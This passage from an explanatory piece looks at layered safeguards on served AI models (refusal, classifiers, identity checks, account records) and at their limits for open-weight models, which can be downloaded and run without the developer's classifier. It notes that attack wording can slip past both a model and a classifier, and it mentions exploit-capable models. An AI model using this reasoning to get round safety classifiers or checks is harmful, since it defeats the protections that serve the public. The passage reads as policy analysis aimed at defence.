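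The layers of safeguards are unlikely to be fully independent. Wording that hides an attack from the model may well hide it from a classifier that reads the same text. An identity check or a record of the account's behaviour over several weeks adds different information, so it should catch more of the attacks that the model fails to refuse. It can also reduce false blocks, but only if the developer relaxes the other layers for users who pass.

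### Out of reach for open weights

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's classifier, even if the developer published one alongside. Nobody checks that person's identity, logs their use or can suspend their access. A company that hosts an open model can take all of these steps with its own customers. This helps against people who depend on hosted services, but an attacker with enough hardware can run the model themselves.

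Mistakes are also harder to correct in an open model. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the government's order, and every Fable user received it. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies that people already have.

Downloadable models also limit what controls on served models can achieve. If a downloadable model can find a flaw, blocking Fable from finding it mainly inconveniences defenders. Classifiers and identity checks protect the public only to the extent that the served model can do more than the best downloadable one, and that lead may shrink quickly. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could still solve most of the company's exploit tasks after the filtering.

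The developer of an open model has to apply any remaining safeguards before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to make the weights resist tampering, or keep the weights private. To choose among these, it needs to know what the model can do without refusal, because users will be able to run the model that way as soon as the weights are public.
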